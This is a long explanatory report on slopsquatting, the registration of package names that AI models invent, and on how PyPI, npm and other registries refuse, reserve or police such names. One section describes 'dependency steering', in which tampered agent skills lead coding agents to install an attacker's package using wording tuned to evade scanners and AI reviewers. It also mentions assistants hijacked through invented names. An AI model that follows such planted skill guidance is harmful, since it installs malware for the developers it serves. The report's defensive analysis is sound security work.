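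Only one registration is known to have carried malware. The 22 uninspected packages could include more, but some of them probably belong to honest programmers, because models invent names that sound sensible for useful software and people who write such software choose similar names. Researchers and defenders also reserve names to keep attackers out. The 1 percent rate therefore covers registrations by anyone, and the rate for attackers alone is lower unless every uninspected package is malicious.

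The count may also miss some attacks on PyPI. When PyPI deletes malware, the package's creation date disappears too, so Churilov could not tell whether such a package appeared before or after the models suggested its name. Churilov put these names in an "unknown" category instead of counting them in the 2,282. npm's security placeholders preserve more of the history, which may be why the one confirmed case is on npm, although only 3 of the 25 registrations were there.

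The dates are encouraging for a registry that wants to reserve names itself. Among the unpublished names, the earliest registration came 13 days after April 30 and the median came after 89 days. The one published name was registered after 47 days. A registry that had run the same questions in April and reserved the results within a week would have secured all 25 names before anyone else registered them. It would still have missed any name that an attacker had taken before the test, because the study counts those names as existing packages.

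Registration can also undermine a method for training models not to invent packages. Churilov describes work in which researchers use the registry to label each name as real or invented and train the model to avoid the invented ones. If an attacker has already registered a name, the researchers will label it as real, and the training will no longer discourage the model from recommending it. At a registration rate of about 1 percent in six months, few names would be mislabeled this way, but those are the names for which a wrong label does the most harm.

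### Names that had already hosted malware

Models also suggest names that attackers used in the past. Churilov found at least 23 suggested names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Thirteen were on npm, where security placeholders had replaced the malware. The other ten were on PyPI, where the packages are gone and only records of the malware remain. The models also suggested 15 npm names whose packages had disappeared from the registry. Fourteen of these had disappeared before the test, and two of the 15 also have malware records.

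These 23 cases don't show that attackers copied the names from models. Models may instead have learned the names from public reports and lists of malicious packages in their training data. Attackers and models could also have arrived at the same names independently, because both tend to produce small variations on popular package names. Registries were dealing with such variations long before AI coding tools existed.

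For a registry, the order of events matters less than whether models still recommend the names. An attacker can find candidates in old malware reports without querying a model, and some of those names will still attract installs. A registry can find the same candidates in its own removal records without paying for model queries. Keeping control of a name after removing malware from it is therefore one of the few precautions against slopsquatting that do not depend on predicting what models will invent.

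### Steering a model to a name the attacker has chosen

Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) show in *Trust Me, Import This* that an attacker can steer a coding agent to a package by tampering with the agent skills that developers share, instead of waiting for a model to make the same mistake repeatedly. In this attack, which they call dependency steering, the attacker registers a package, edits a useful skill so that it nudges the agent towards that package, and distributes the skill through a public marketplace, a code repository or a project template. When a developer who has installed the skill asks for ordinary code, the agent imports or installs the attacker's package.

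The attacker does not need to alter the model, its training data or the developer's requests. A skill also lasts longer than a single misleading message, because the agent reloads it for each new task and treats it as trusted guidance. This route is realistic, since skills containing `react-codeshift` reached 237 repositories although nobody was trying to spread them.

Liu and colleagues measured success by the targeted hallucination rate. They gave an agent ordinary coding requests together with the altered skill, and counted how often the attacker's package appeared in the imports, install commands or dependency files in its answers. Other invented packages did not count. The simplest attack told the agent outright to prefer a certain package. This had some effect, but a person who read the skill could easily spot the instruction.

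The researchers then used an automated search to find less obvious wording that kept the skill's apparent purpose. The new wording raised the rate substantially on open models such as Llama 3.1, Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder, and it also worked on models and types of task that they had not used to develop it. The scanners and AI reviewers they tried had difficulty detecting the changes. The open models are fairly small, so we can't infer from this result how readily the strongest commercial agents would follow such a skill. The experiments also ended with the agent's answer, and no real user installed anything.

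Dependency steering defeats any defense that relies on a list of names models tend to invent. The attacker can choose any unregistered name, including one that no model would produce unprompted and that resembles no existing package. The registry never sees the skill, only a new package from a new account, followed by installs from people with no obvious connection to its publisher. It therefore has to judge the package by its contents and history.

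Attackers can also claim invented names outside package registries. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, July 2026) reports that researchers used this technique against popular AI assistants and got their own code to run on the users' side. The researchers worry that attackers could use invented names to hijack large numbers of computers and control them as a network, called a botnet. In principle, the same weakness affects anything that an assistant fetches by name and that a stranger can register, such as a code repository or a web domain. PyPI and npm don't control those names, so even a perfect rule for package names wouldn't prevent these attacks.

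## What did past typosquatting campaigns teach registries?

Researchers have confirmed few slopsquatting attacks, so the closest evidence comes from typosquatting, which registries have dealt with for about ten years. After choosing a name, both kinds of attacker publish a package from an ordinary account and wait for someone to install it. Past campaigns show fairly well how these attackers behave, but the evidence on which countermeasures worked is much weaker, because registries have seldom counted malicious packages before and after a change.

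### A student's experiment in 2015 and 2016

For a bachelor's thesis at the University of Hamburg, Nikolai Tschacher tested how many people install a package by mistake. Over several months, Tschacher uploaded 214 packages to PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the registry for Ruby. Each contained a program that ran during installation and sent the machine's IP address, operating system and user rights to a university server. Some of the names were misspellings that Tschacher thought people would make, and an algorithm generated others by changing a character or two. The rest were names of modules that come with the programming language and therefore had no package of their own.

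The server received reports from 17,289 distinct IP addresses, 15,221 of them through PyPI, 1,631 through RubyGems and 525 through npm. At least 43.6 percent of the machines ran the program with administrator rights, which would have let real malware change anything on them. A whole office may share one IP address, but these figures are still better evidence than download counts, because each report came from a machine that had run the code.

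Installations varied widely between packages, with an average of 92 and a standard deviation of 433. The least successful package had one installation, and the most successful, `urllib2`, had 3,929 in almost two weeks, about a fifth of the total. `urllib2` is a module built into Python 2, so the people who tried to install it had spelled its name correctly but were wrong about where it came from. Models make a similar mistake when they put an import name into an install command.

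Tschacher's program also read the history of install commands on some machines. The same wrong names recurred across the 1,454 machines that sent this history, and the most common appeared on 90 of them (6 percent). An attacker could then register those names and collect more histories from the new victims.

Tschacher recommended that package managers stop running a package's code during installation, but npm's program didn't stop doing so by default until 2026. The thesis also proposed that registries alert their administrators to new names close to popular ones, and block missing names that appear often in logs of failed requests. Nesbitt later suggested using these logs the same way against slopsquatting.

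In 2017, PyPI closed one of these gaps by refusing new packages named after modules in Python's standard library, according to LWN, a news site for Linux and free software. The rule stops anyone from repeating the `urllib2` trick with those names, but whether it reduced the number of attacks is unknown, because attackers can pick other names.

### crossenv and npm's punctuation rule

The best-documented early attack on npm used `crossenv`, an imitation of `cross-env` and ENISA's example of typosquatting. On July 19, 2017, a user called hacktask published a set of packages that sent environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, to an outside server. Another user noticed 13 days later, on August 1, and told npm through Twitter. npm removed about 40 packages and published download counts for 38 of them.

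`crossenv` had 679 downloads, but npm estimated that at most 50 were real installations. Mirrors alone give any package 30 to 40 downloads, and hacktask had published 16 versions of `crossenv`. Of the other 37 packages, 35 had fewer than 100 downloads each, little more than mirrors alone would produce, so most of the victims probably installed `crossenv`.

npm banned hacktask's email address but conceded that this would not keep the person behind it from coming back. It also built a tool that flagged new names similar to existing ones, and staff reviewed the flagged packages by hand, acting in a few cases. In December 2017 it added an automatic rule. When somebody publishes a package for the first time, npm strips the punctuation from its name and refuses it if the result matches an existing package treated the same way. Because `react-native` exists, nobody can publish `reactnative`.

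The rule would have stopped `crossenv`, the one package that mattered, along with hacktask's imitations of `babel-cli`, `grunt-cli` and `node-sass`, which also just dropped a hyphen. It would probably have let through most of the 38 packages, since they added "node" or ".js" to a real name or changed a letter. When npm announced the rule, it didn't say how many names it expected to refuse, and it published no comparison of typosquats before and after.

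### Most confusing names are not typing errors

Typosquatting attackers have mostly relied on kinds of confusion other than typing errors. *Beyond Typosquatting* (Neupane, Holmes et al., 2023) sorts 1,232 documented attacks on npm, PyPI and RubyGems since 2016 into 13 categories by how the name misleads. To develop the categories, five researchers independently labelled the same samples and revised the categories until they agreed almost perfectly. The table groups the 13 categories into eight rows, and some attacks have more than one label.

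| How the name misleads | Illustration | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hyphen, dot or underscore added, removed or swapped | `reactnative` for `react-native` | 741 |
| Owner's prefix missing or merged into the name | A package without the `@company/` of the original | 208 |
| Word or number added | The language's name in front of a library's name | 30 |
| Words reordered, inflected or replaced | A plural for a singular, or one familiar word for another | 25 |
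| Letters that look or sound alike, or regional spelling | "Colour" for "color" | 14 |
| Part of the name removed | `urllib` for `urllib3` | 11 |
| Familiar brand or technology, with no particular package imitated | A company's name joined to "client" | 5 |
| One character changed, with no better explanation | Two letters swapped | Most of the rest |

Categories that depend on confusion about the name, rather than a one-character difference, make up 82 percent of the attacks. That share falls to 43 percent without one RubyGems campaign, in which somebody automatically generated 722 names by changing the punctuation of real ones. Another 207 attacks come from one company's report of a single npm campaign. Seven campaigns account for 1,077 of the 1,232 attacks, so the table describes the habits of a few attackers better than the mistakes users make.

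Smaller collections show a similar pattern. LWN reports that researchers sorted PyPI attacks by edit distance and found that all 18 misspellings were one or two edits from the real name, while 17 of the 24 names that relied on confusion were at least three edits away. The investment firm IQT found the same mixture of misspelling and confusion in PyPI attacks from 2017 to 2020. More recently, Sonatype examined 4,309 malicious packages. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Move Past Typosquatting to Realistic Package Impersonation*, 91 percent used plausible variants of a name, such as an apparent plugin or helper for a known project, and 9 percent used misspellings. Sonatype sells protection against such packages, and its categories differ from Neupane's, so their figures can't be compared to show a trend.

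An unusual name is also weak evidence that a package is malicious. Neupane and colleagues turned 11 of their categories of confusing names into automatic rules and ran them on the whole of npm, comparing little-used packages with popular ones. Of the 210,741 packages the rules flagged, only 168, or 0.08 percent, appeared in databases of known malware. That is about three times the rate of 0.027 percent among 150,000 packages the rules had not flagged. The true share of malware among flagged packages is presumably higher, since the databases are incomplete.

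When the researchers reported their results, npm's staff told them that they investigate only breaches of npm's terms, which do not forbid confusing names. The researchers themselves recommended using the rules to warn people instead of blocking installations.

### Mass uploads and closed sign-ups

Nearly every typosquatted name fails, so attackers publish many of them. PyPI's volunteers and small staff have had trouble keeping up, even when the packages were harmless. Sophos, a security company, describes a supposed research project that uploaded 3,950 packages, which PyPI's team had to find and delete.

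On May 20, 2023, PyPI's administrators announced that they had stopped accepting new accounts and projects because malicious ones were arriving faster than they could handle with several colleagues on leave. The suspension lasted about 29 hours, according to Computing's *PyPI repository restored after temporarily suspending new activity*. PyPI held 448,941 projects at the time, and The Stack quotes someone who burned out after two weeks of dealing with its malicious packages.

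PyPI closed sign-ups again from December 27, 2023, to January 2, 2024, according to SC Media (2024). The third suspension came on March 28, 2024, after an attacker uploaded many typosquats whose `setup.py` files fetched a program that steals data. It lasted 10 hours and 40 minutes, according to the timestamps in Python Infrastructure's notice, *PyPI New User Registration and New Project Creation Temporarily Suspended* (2024).

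RubyGems did the same in May 2026. Cimpanu (2026), in *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff*, describes hundreds of malicious packages meant to attack the registry's engineers through their browsers. The attack put the same strain on the registry as typosquatting, but it was not typosquatting because the attacker did not need developers to install anything by mistake. Pingoru's *RubyGems Outage History*, which reproduces the official notices, shows that RubyGems removed more than 500 packages, kept registration closed until May 16 and planned tighter rate limits on account creation. Existing users could still install and publish packages.

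Gridinsoft's *RubyGems May Attack* (2026) cites a September 2026 report in which Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx attribute an attack on RubyGems to OpenAI agents. If the attribution is right, it matters because tests meant to tell people from scripts may not stop an agent that can use a website as a person does.

A suspension stops the creation of new accounts, but it also shuts out honest newcomers. It doesn't affect accounts that attackers have already prepared unless it also covers new projects, as PyPI's did. PyPI needed three suspensions within eleven months, so any deterrent effect was short. Neither registry published how many malicious uploads arrived in the weeks before and after.

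### Email bans and their replacement

PyPI has also made accounts harder to create. By June 2024 it had added puzzles to keep out bots, required verified email addresses, limited the rate of requests and blocked providers of throwaway addresses. After a campaign of more than 160 projects from accounts that all used Outlook addresses, it banned `outlook.com` and `hotmail.com` from new registrations. PyPI's *Prohibiting Outlook email domains* (2024) calls earlier email blocks "very impactful" but gives no numbers. It says attackers paid bot operators who could get past Outlook's sign-up checks.

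PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) gives an unusually complete timeline of another campaign, which arrived within about a year through a different email provider. The first account appeared on June 9, 2025, and 46 more followed within three hours on June 11. On June 24 another 207 appeared in four hours, about one every 70 seconds. Between June 26 and July 11 these accounts published 1,525 projects, an average of six per account, including 740 on June 30 alone.

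The projects contained no code, and PyPI thought the campaign might have been a rehearsal. It also suspected that some names came from the commands that popular projects install, which can differ from the package names. Lanyado's `huggingface-cli` is one such name. These names attract both squatters and models, because a person or a model who knows the command can easily assume that the package has the same name.

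PyPI's administrators learned of the campaign on July 8 from a user who was working with the model Claude Sonnet 4. The model had recommended a project that did not exist, and PyPI used the word "slopsquatting". PyPI does not say that the attacker took names from a model, and the variety of names makes that unlikely for most of them. By July 8 the campaign had been publishing for 12 days and had uploaded 1,497 of its 1,525 projects. PyPI's existing barriers had not stopped the attacker from creating accounts or alerted the administrators. PyPI then removed the projects, disabled the accounts and banned the `inbox.ru` email domain.

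In October 2026 PyPI replaced the Outlook ban with a check by an outside reputation service. PyPI's *Checking email reputation, and allowing Outlook again* (2026) explains that a list of domains cannot distinguish a throwaway alias at a large provider from an ordinary customer's address, so the ban had kept out legitimate users for 28 months. The service now judges whether each new address that passes PyPI's lists is disposable. If it finds that a whole domain is disposable, PyPI automatically adds the domain to its list.

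After about a month, PyPI had blocked 62 disposable domains and refused more than 120 attempts to use a disposable address on an otherwise valid domain. The great majority of checks had found nothing wrong. These are the most concrete results PyPI has published for a measure of this kind, but they count only refusals, and a refused person can try again with an address that passes. The announcement doesn't report the number of malicious projects before or after the change, or how many honest users were refused by mistake. The service also looks only for disposable addresses, so it can miss attackers who use durable ones, as the `inbox.ru` campaign shows.

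Two-factor login, which requires a code or hardware key as well as a password, defends against account takeover. Since January 2024, PyPI has required it for everyone who manages projects there, and npm began requiring it for maintainers of its most important packages in 2022. It does not keep out attackers who open their own accounts. The first `inbox.ru` account had two-factor login and a publishing token on the day it was created.

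| Response | When | What the registry published about its effect |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI refuses names of standard-library modules | 2017 | No count of attacks before and after |
| npm refuses names that differ only in punctuation | December 2017 | No count of attacks before and after |
| PyPI suspends sign-ups | May 2023, December 2023, March 2024 | Start and end times |
| PyPI requires two-factor login | January 2024 | No count that concerns squatted names |
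| PyPI bans Outlook addresses | June 2024 to October 2026 | A general statement that email blocks help |
| PyPI bans `inbox.ru` addresses | July 2025 | Size of the campaign that prompted it |
| PyPI checks email reputation | Autumn 2026 | 62 domains blocked and 120 attempts refused in about a month |

Even if the registries published counts of the malware they found, those counts would not show whether a new control worked. Attackers change their targets for their own reasons, and a registry that improves its scanning finds more malware even when no more is arriving. A better test would apply the control to a random part of the new accounts for a few weeks, then compare how much malware the accounts with and without it later published. None of the announcements describes such a test.

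### How long malicious packages last

Malicious packages have stayed on registries for anywhere from an hour to years. `crossenv` lasted 13 days, and the malicious package that Anthropic's model published by accident in 2026 lasted about one hour. *CHASE* (2026), a study of AI agents that analyse Python malware, cites a package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024. It was downloaded 37,100 times, or about 840 times a month, though mirrors and scanners must account for some of these downloads, as they did for `crossenv`.

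Average lifetimes of malicious packages are hard to interpret because a study can only include malware that somebody has found. The averages therefore leave out undetected packages, which last the longest.

A package can also remain available after the registry removes it. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) looked for known malicious packages on four Chinese mirrors of PyPI and found 1,791 of them. The mirror at Tsinghua University still held 89 percent. More than 72 percent of reported packages remained on mirrors for an extended period after their discovery. These shares may be too high, because part of the study's collection came from packages that the mirrors had kept. Even so, a developer whose package manager uses a mirror can install malware that PyPI deleted long ago, and the same would be true of a malicious package under an invented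 name.

Guo and colleagues also show that malicious packages take little work to make. Those on PyPI contained two Python files on average, and the malicious part was always shorter than 115 lines, usually because it downloaded the real payload from elsewhere. An attacker therefore loses almost nothing if such a package is removed after a day.

### Registries that review first uploads by hand

Some software collections have a person look at each new package. CRAN, the main registry for the statistical language R, runs automatic checks on every submission, and volunteers inspect packages that are new to it, usually answering within days. Debian, a Linux distribution, is stricter. Only developers the project has vetted may upload, so a newcomer needs one of them as a sponsor. A small team then examines every new package, mostly to check its licensing and whether it belongs in Debian. Packages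 have at times waited months for this review.

Neither CRAN nor Debian has had a publicly known wave of squatted names like those on npm, PyPI and RubyGems. Package review may be the reason, but there are other possible explanations. Both collections are much smaller and offer an attacker fewer victims. Researchers have also looked elsewhere. Neupane and colleagues searched the security advisories of npm, PyPI and RubyGems along with general databases, so they would probably have missed a small attack on CRAN. In Debian's case, vetting uploaders may matter more than inspecting packages, because it denies attackers the free anonymous accounts that squatting depends on.

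Reviews of first uploads also don't cover later versions. In 2024 a contributor who had spent years earning trust put a back door into the compression tool xz, and it reached Debian's development versions. A slopsquatter could likewise pass the first review with a harmless package and add malicious code in an update.

For PyPI and npm, the main obstacle to reviewing every new package is labour. PyPI grew from 448,941 projects in May 2023 to about 857,000 in November 2026, a net gain of about 320 a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take 53 hours of work a day, and PyPI once had to close because it could not delete malware fast enough. npm's net gain since April 2022 has been around 1,400 packages a day, which would take more than 230 hours to review. An attacker could also flood the review queue, as the 740 projects that arrived on June 30, 2025, would have done. Reviewing only the packages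 that an automatic check has flagged, as npm's staff did in 2017, takes far less work but misses any malicious package that the check misses.

### What carries over to invented names

Slopsquatters can register names as cheaply as typosquatters do, so they too can accept that most names will attract few victims and that packages will be removed. In Tschacher's experiment, one name out of 214 brought a fifth of the installations, and the hacktask campaign probably got most of its real victims from one name out of 38. Quick removal does little to stop attackers who can replace a package for free. It matters even less for invented names, because models keep recommending them after the package is gone.

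Slopsquatters, however, don't need bulk uploads. Typosquatters register many names because they have to guess which mistakes people will make, but slopsquatters can first query the models to see which names they produce. An attacker could publish the ten most common names from one account with a real email address and two-factor login, and none of PyPI's sign-up controls would detect it. Those controls help against floods like the August 2026 wave on npm, but they mainly limit how many packages an attacker can publish.

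The larger difference is that many invented names resemble no existing package. Typosquatters need victims who are looking for popular packages, and Neupane and colleagues cite an estimate that the top 1 percent of packages receive over 99 percent of downloads. A registry can therefore focus its similarity check, the rule that refuses new names too close to existing ones, on a few thousand packages. It has no such short list for invented names. The closest match to these names in Neupane's data is the group of five that used a familiar term without imitating any package. The researchers wrote no rule for that group because a well-known brand or technology in a name was too weak a signal.

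An invented name also has no original whose users or maintainer would notice the copy. The person who exposed `crossenv` could see that it resembled `cross-env`. In the `inbox.ru` case, the warning came from a user who questioned a model's recommendation. A coding agent that installed the package on its own might not have raised an alarm.

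## Can a registry refuse or reserve risky names?

A registry can refuse a new name because it is too close to an existing one, or it can keep a list of names that nobody may register. Registries developed both measures to counter typosquatting and spam. The measures also stop some slopsquatters, because about half of the names invented by all five of Churilov's models are a single edit away from a registered package. The other half are not that close to any registered name, so a registry can block them only if it knows them in advance.

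### PyPI's six checks

A programmer's walkthrough at kelaenderkoe.pages.dev quotes the function in PyPI's public source code that PyPI uses to decide whether to allow a new project's name. The function runs six checks in order and stops at the first one the name fails.

1. **Characters.** The name may contain only letters, digits, dots, hyphens and underscores, and it must begin and end with a letter or digit.
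2. **Standard library.** The name may not match a module that comes with Python. According to PyPI's *Common questions*, this covers every major version since 2.5.
3. **Existing projects.** PyPI puts the name in lower case and turns each run of dots, hyphens and underscores into one hyphen, a step called normalization. If the result matches an existing project, PyPI refuses the name. `My_Package` and `my-package` therefore count as the same name.
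4. **Prohibited-name list.** PyPI's administrators keep a list of names that nobody may register, and PyPI normalizes the new name before looking it up there.
5. **Look-alike folding.** PyPI deletes all dots, hyphens and underscores, changes every "l" and "i" to "1" and every "o" to "0", and compares the result with every existing name treated the same way.
6. **Typing errors.** The name may not be a common misspelling of any of the roughly 200 projects that other projects rely on most.

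The table applies today's checks to two real names as if nobody had registered them yet. The first is `nomadtools`, the command that the `nomad-tools` project installs. PyPI refused the name, so the project's maintainer asked for it in the forum thread *Pypi rename package to similar name without dash*. The second is `huggingface-cli`, which models invented and Lanyado registered in 2024.

| Check | `nomadtools` | `huggingface-cli` |
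|---|---|---|
| Characters | Passes | Passes |
| Standard library | Passes | Passes |
| Existing projects | Passes, because the hyphen makes `nomad-tools` a different name | Passes |
| Prohibited-name list | Passes | Passes, unless PyPI has added it since 2024 |
| Look-alike folding | Fails, because both names become `n0madt001s` | Passes, because `hugg1ngfacec11` differs from `hugg1ngfacehub` |
| Typing errors | PyPI does not get this far | Passes |

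Look-alike folding protects every project on PyPI, but it covers only differences in punctuation and a few similar characters. The typing-error check covers more kinds of mistakes but protects only about 200 projects. Neither stops `huggingface-cli`, which replaces the last word of the real name, `huggingface-hub`, with another plausible word, so only the prohibited-name list could have blocked it.

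PyPI's administrators use that list mostly to react to abuse. One maintainer estimates that spammers had used about 90 percent of the names on it. Other entries are preventive, such as `requirements.txt`, which PyPI blocks because people who mean to type `pip install -r requirements.txt` often leave out the `-r`. PyPI also blocked `freethreading` at the request of the Linux distribution Fedora, which wanted to avoid a clash with its own package names. To block a name, administrators used to have to edit PyPI's source code or register the name themselves. The list is now in a database, so adding a few hundred invented names would be technically simple.

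### Checks on npm and other registries

PyPI treats `my-package`, `my_package` and `my.package` as one name, but npm treats them as three (*Typosquatting in package managers*, 2025). npm therefore needs its 2017 punctuation rule, which would refuse `nomadtools` if npm already held `nomad-tools`, just as PyPI does.

npm's rule against names that match an existing package once punctuation is removed doesn't block a blend of two names. Without punctuation, `react-codeshift` becomes `reactcodeshift`, which matches neither `jscodeshift` nor `reactcodemod`, so npm let Eriksen register it eight years after introducing the rule.

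npm's policies also promise to block names that closely resemble those of popular packages, according to Al-Zofi (2025), in *AI-Induced Supply-Chain Compromise*, a review of registry policies. In practice some such names exist. *Typosquatting in package managers* found `lodas`, `lodah` and `1odash` on npm next to the popular `lodash`. They may be older than the check, or npm may hold some of them itself. PyPI's folding would have refused `1odash`, because both it and `lodash` become `10dash`.

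crates.io, the registry for the programming language Rust, detects typosquats with typomania, a tool that the Rust Foundation maintains. RubyGems gives names to whoever claims them first, but its policy forbids packages that exist only to reserve a name. Like npm's ban on reserving names, this policy can remove an idle squatter. It does not stop an attacker who uploads a working package.

### How often similarity checks are wrong

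Few reliable error rates exist for these checks. To measure how many attacks a check misses, researchers must know which package each attacker was imitating, and most public records of malicious packages leave that out. One collection has more than 17,000 entries, most of which don't name a target. The dataset behind *Typosquatting in package managers* includes only the 143 attacks with a clear target.

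The same article reports a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent for SpellBound, a detector that Taylor and colleagues published in 2020. SpellBound looks for packages whose names resemble popular ones and whose download patterns are suspicious, and it caught a real typosquat on npm during testing. PyPI gets roughly 320 new projects a day, so at the same rate it would wrongly refuse almost 600 a year. A registry would probably have a higher rate, because a newly registered package has no download history.

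PyPI's experience is less encouraging. When its developers discussed blocking names too close to those of popular packages, they found that a rule against names within two edits would have missed 22 of 40 past typosquats. PyPI also tried an automatic monitor for new names that might be typosquats, but withdrew it because it raised too many false alarms, even for staff who only wanted leads to investigate. Programmers like short names, which are often within two edits of each other by accident.

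PyPI rarely removes a package just because its name is confusing. In the forum thread *Typo squatting on PyPI*, users reported harmless packages with names very close to NumPy and other well-known projects. A person who handles PyPI's malware reports replied that most such packages stay until there is a clear sign of abuse, and argued that any project could turn malicious later, whatever its name. This approach is reasonable if a registry can act quickly once a package changes, but it makes the decision at registration more important.

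### How many invented names are already closed

The early list that Churilov sent to PyPI's security team in April 2026 contained 121 PyPI names. The team replied that its prohibited-name list and normalization rules left 41 of them open to registration. It did not say which 41, or how many of the other 80 each measure blocked.

Churilov later cut the PyPI list from 121 names to 88. PyPI had already closed between 47 and 80 of those 88 names, or 53 to 91 percent, depending on how many of the 41 open names were among the 33 removed.

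npm's rules seem to stop fewer invented names. Socket reviewed the 18 npm names on the early list and judged that an outsider could register 12. Of the other six, four use the prefix that the Ember project owns, one was already a package, and one was a security placeholder. By this count, npm's similarity check had not closed a single name. But Socket does not run npm, and npm might still refuse some of the 12 if somebody tried to upload them, since five are one edit away from an existing package.

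A stricter rule could refuse any new name within one edit of an existing package. This would block 54 of the 104 names on Churilov's corrected list, 49 of them on PyPI. PyPI's current typo check covers only about 200 projects, whereas Churilov compared the invented names with every package on the registries.

Extending the rule to two edits would block 81 of the 104 names, but it would also refuse many honest ones. A six-character name made of lowercase letters, digits and hyphens has fewer than 500 possible neighbours one edit away and roughly 100,000 two edits away. On a registry as full as PyPI, a short new name is likely to be within two edits of an existing one by chance. A match is therefore weak evidence of whether a model invented the name, an attacker copied it or an honest programmer chose it.

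### What blocking the shared names would achieve

The table divides the 6,363 invented mentions in Churilov's data between the names that all five models invented and the rest.

| Invented names | Names | Mentions | Share of all mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI, one edit from a registered package | 49 | 1,546 | 24.3% |
| PyPI, further away | 39 | 944 | 14.8% |
| npm, open to anyone by Socket's count | 12 | 61 | 1.0% |
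| npm, under Ember's prefix | 4 | 148 | 2.3% |
| All names shared by the five models | 104 | 2,699 | 42.4% |
| Names that one to four models invented | 2,178 | 3,664 | 57.6% |

Blocking all 104 names would ensure that 42 percent of the mentions led to an error message instead of an attacker's package. Most of this benefit would be on PyPI. The 12 open npm names account for only 61 mentions, and the Ember names are already safe.

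The gain over today's rules is smaller, because PyPI has already closed at least 47 of its 88 names to registration. Churilov does not report how often the models mentioned the open ones. If the mentions were spread evenly over the 88 names, the 41 that might still be open would account for about 1,160 mentions, or 18 percent of the total. The true figure could be higher if the models mentioned the open names more often than the others, or much lower if few of the 41 are still on the corrected list. PyPI could settle this by checking the list against its own rules.

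Blocking the remaining 2,178 names would be much less efficient. They came up fewer than two times each on average, compared with 26 times for the shared names. There are 21 times as many of them, but they account for only 1.4 times as many mentions. Each is also worth less to an attacker, but a patient attacker can register many of them for free.

These shares are based on mentions, and the number of installs behind them is unknown. A blocklist cannot help with packages that already exist, such as `faiss`, which the models in Raj and Sahu's tests suggested in place of `faiss-cpu` or `faiss-gpu`. It also would not stop dependency steering, in which the attacker picks the name.

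### Who would compile the list, and how long it would last

Al-Zofi's review found in late 2025 that registries generally had no system for reserving names invented by AI models. It proposes a shared reporting process, like the one for software vulnerabilities, so that researchers could have new names blocked as they find them.

Researchers have trouble reporting names invented by AI models to npm. Churilov could send a list of them to PyPI, but npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports, and its support site redirected them to a program that pays for reports of software vulnerabilities. Churilov considered that program unsuitable for academic disclosure and turned to Socket, which can review npm names but cannot block them.

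Registries could also compile much of the list themselves by testing each major model and using their own logs of failed requests. PyPI holds every project's files, which show the project's import names and the commands it installs. Models often mistake these for package names, as they did with `huggingface-cli`. Reserving those of the most popular projects would block many invented names without querying a model.

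Churilov's results suggest that a list of shared names would also work against models that the registry had not tested. Suppose a registry tested only four of the five models and blocked every name that all four invented. Averaged over the five choices of which model to leave out, the list would contain 130 names. The untested model would also invent 104 of them, or 80 percent. These 104 are the names that all five models share, and across the five cases the lists would cover 42 percent of the untested models' invented mentions.

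Real use would give a less favourable result than this calculation, because the models all date from the same six months and answered the same questions, while a new model's users will ask about software that did not exist in 2026. The full list of invented names carries over much less well, even between models from one company. Churilov's overlap measure for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is only 0.18, which means that each list would contain about 30 percent of the other's names if the lists were equally long. A registry would therefore do better to keep a short list of names that several companies' models invent, add to it with each new generation of models, and keep the old entries, since agent skills may still contain them.

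### What blocked names cost honest publishers

Blocking every name that models invent could turn away honest programmers who want some of those names. Churilov's registration count gives a rough idea of how many. In about six months, at most 22 honest publishers registered an invented name for a package with files in it.

Blocking the 104 shared names would have done almost no harm to honest publishers over those months, since only one was registered, and that package was empty. However, PyPI had already closed more than half of its share of the names to registration, so the count leaves out any honest publishers it turned away. The harm also grows with time, because a name blocked in 2026 may suit a project started in 2030.

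Similarity checks are harder on honest publishers than a short list would be, as the maintainer of `nomad-tools` found. According to the walkthrough, look-alike folding refuses names very easily. PyPI's error message does not show which project the name resembles, so the walkthrough's author wrote a small program to find out. In the thread *Checking if a package name is allowed or forbidden/reserved on PyPI*, a publisher learned that a name was unavailable only when an upload failed, although no project appeared under that name. Registries could remove much of this frustration by letting people test a name before they build a project around it.

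PEP 541, a Python Enhancement Proposal, sets PyPI's rules for disputed names. A new owner can take over an abandoned project if, among other conditions, the current owner cannot be reached and has published nothing for 12 months. These conditions don't apply to a prohibited name, which has no owner, so a publisher who wants one has to persuade PyPI's staff to lift the block. PyPI's support tracker has separate categories for prohibited names and names refused by look-alike folding.

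People have to review appeals, and PyPI's first support specialist described an "ever growing backlog" of account-recovery and PEP 541 requests. Blocking a few hundred names would probably add little to it, since few people tried to register the shared ones. A one-edit rule covering all of PyPI would add far more, because it would also refuse names that no model has invented.

### When the list leaks

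A list of names a registry has already blocked is of little use to an attacker on that registry. A list of names that are still open, like the one Churilov accidentally published, is dangerous. Another user's copy of that list is still public, and Churilov's comparison of listed and unlisted names was too small to show that such a leak is harmless.

It is safest to block the names before discussing them. If a registry blocked a list of invented names within hours of receiving it, a later leak would not harm its own users. A leak could still help attackers elsewhere, because a name that PyPI has blocked may be open on another registry. Registries could reduce this risk by sharing their lists privately and checking which names are open on each registry.

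### When defenders take the names themselves

Without a registry-run list, some defenders have registered risky names themselves. In the largest known case, PyPI suspected in 2025 that a malicious outsider had used `inbox.ru` accounts to create 1,525 empty projects. PyPI's *inbox.ru Domain Prohibition Follow-up* (2025) explains that the projects came from the internal security team of the company that owns the email domain. The team had taken the names to keep attackers from using them against the company's own systems. The company apologised and stopped the practice, and PyPI lifted its ban on the domain.

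The team's purpose was defensive, but the projects confused users, took up the administrators' time and led to a ban that also affected the domain's other customers. PyPI counts empty packages as name squatting, whatever the publisher's motive, and it removed all of them, so the company was protected only until someone noticed the packages.

A group called SquatGuard tried the same approach on a smaller scale, registering names that begin with `mcp-`. Many tools that connect AI models to other software use this prefix. In the thread *Slopsquatting for the common good*, one of SquatGuard's founders said the group wanted to act before attackers did and was open to an institution taking over. Another user, who had once tried mass registration with good intentions, replied that the practice breaks PEP 541 and that PyPI's administrators should prohibit the names instead.

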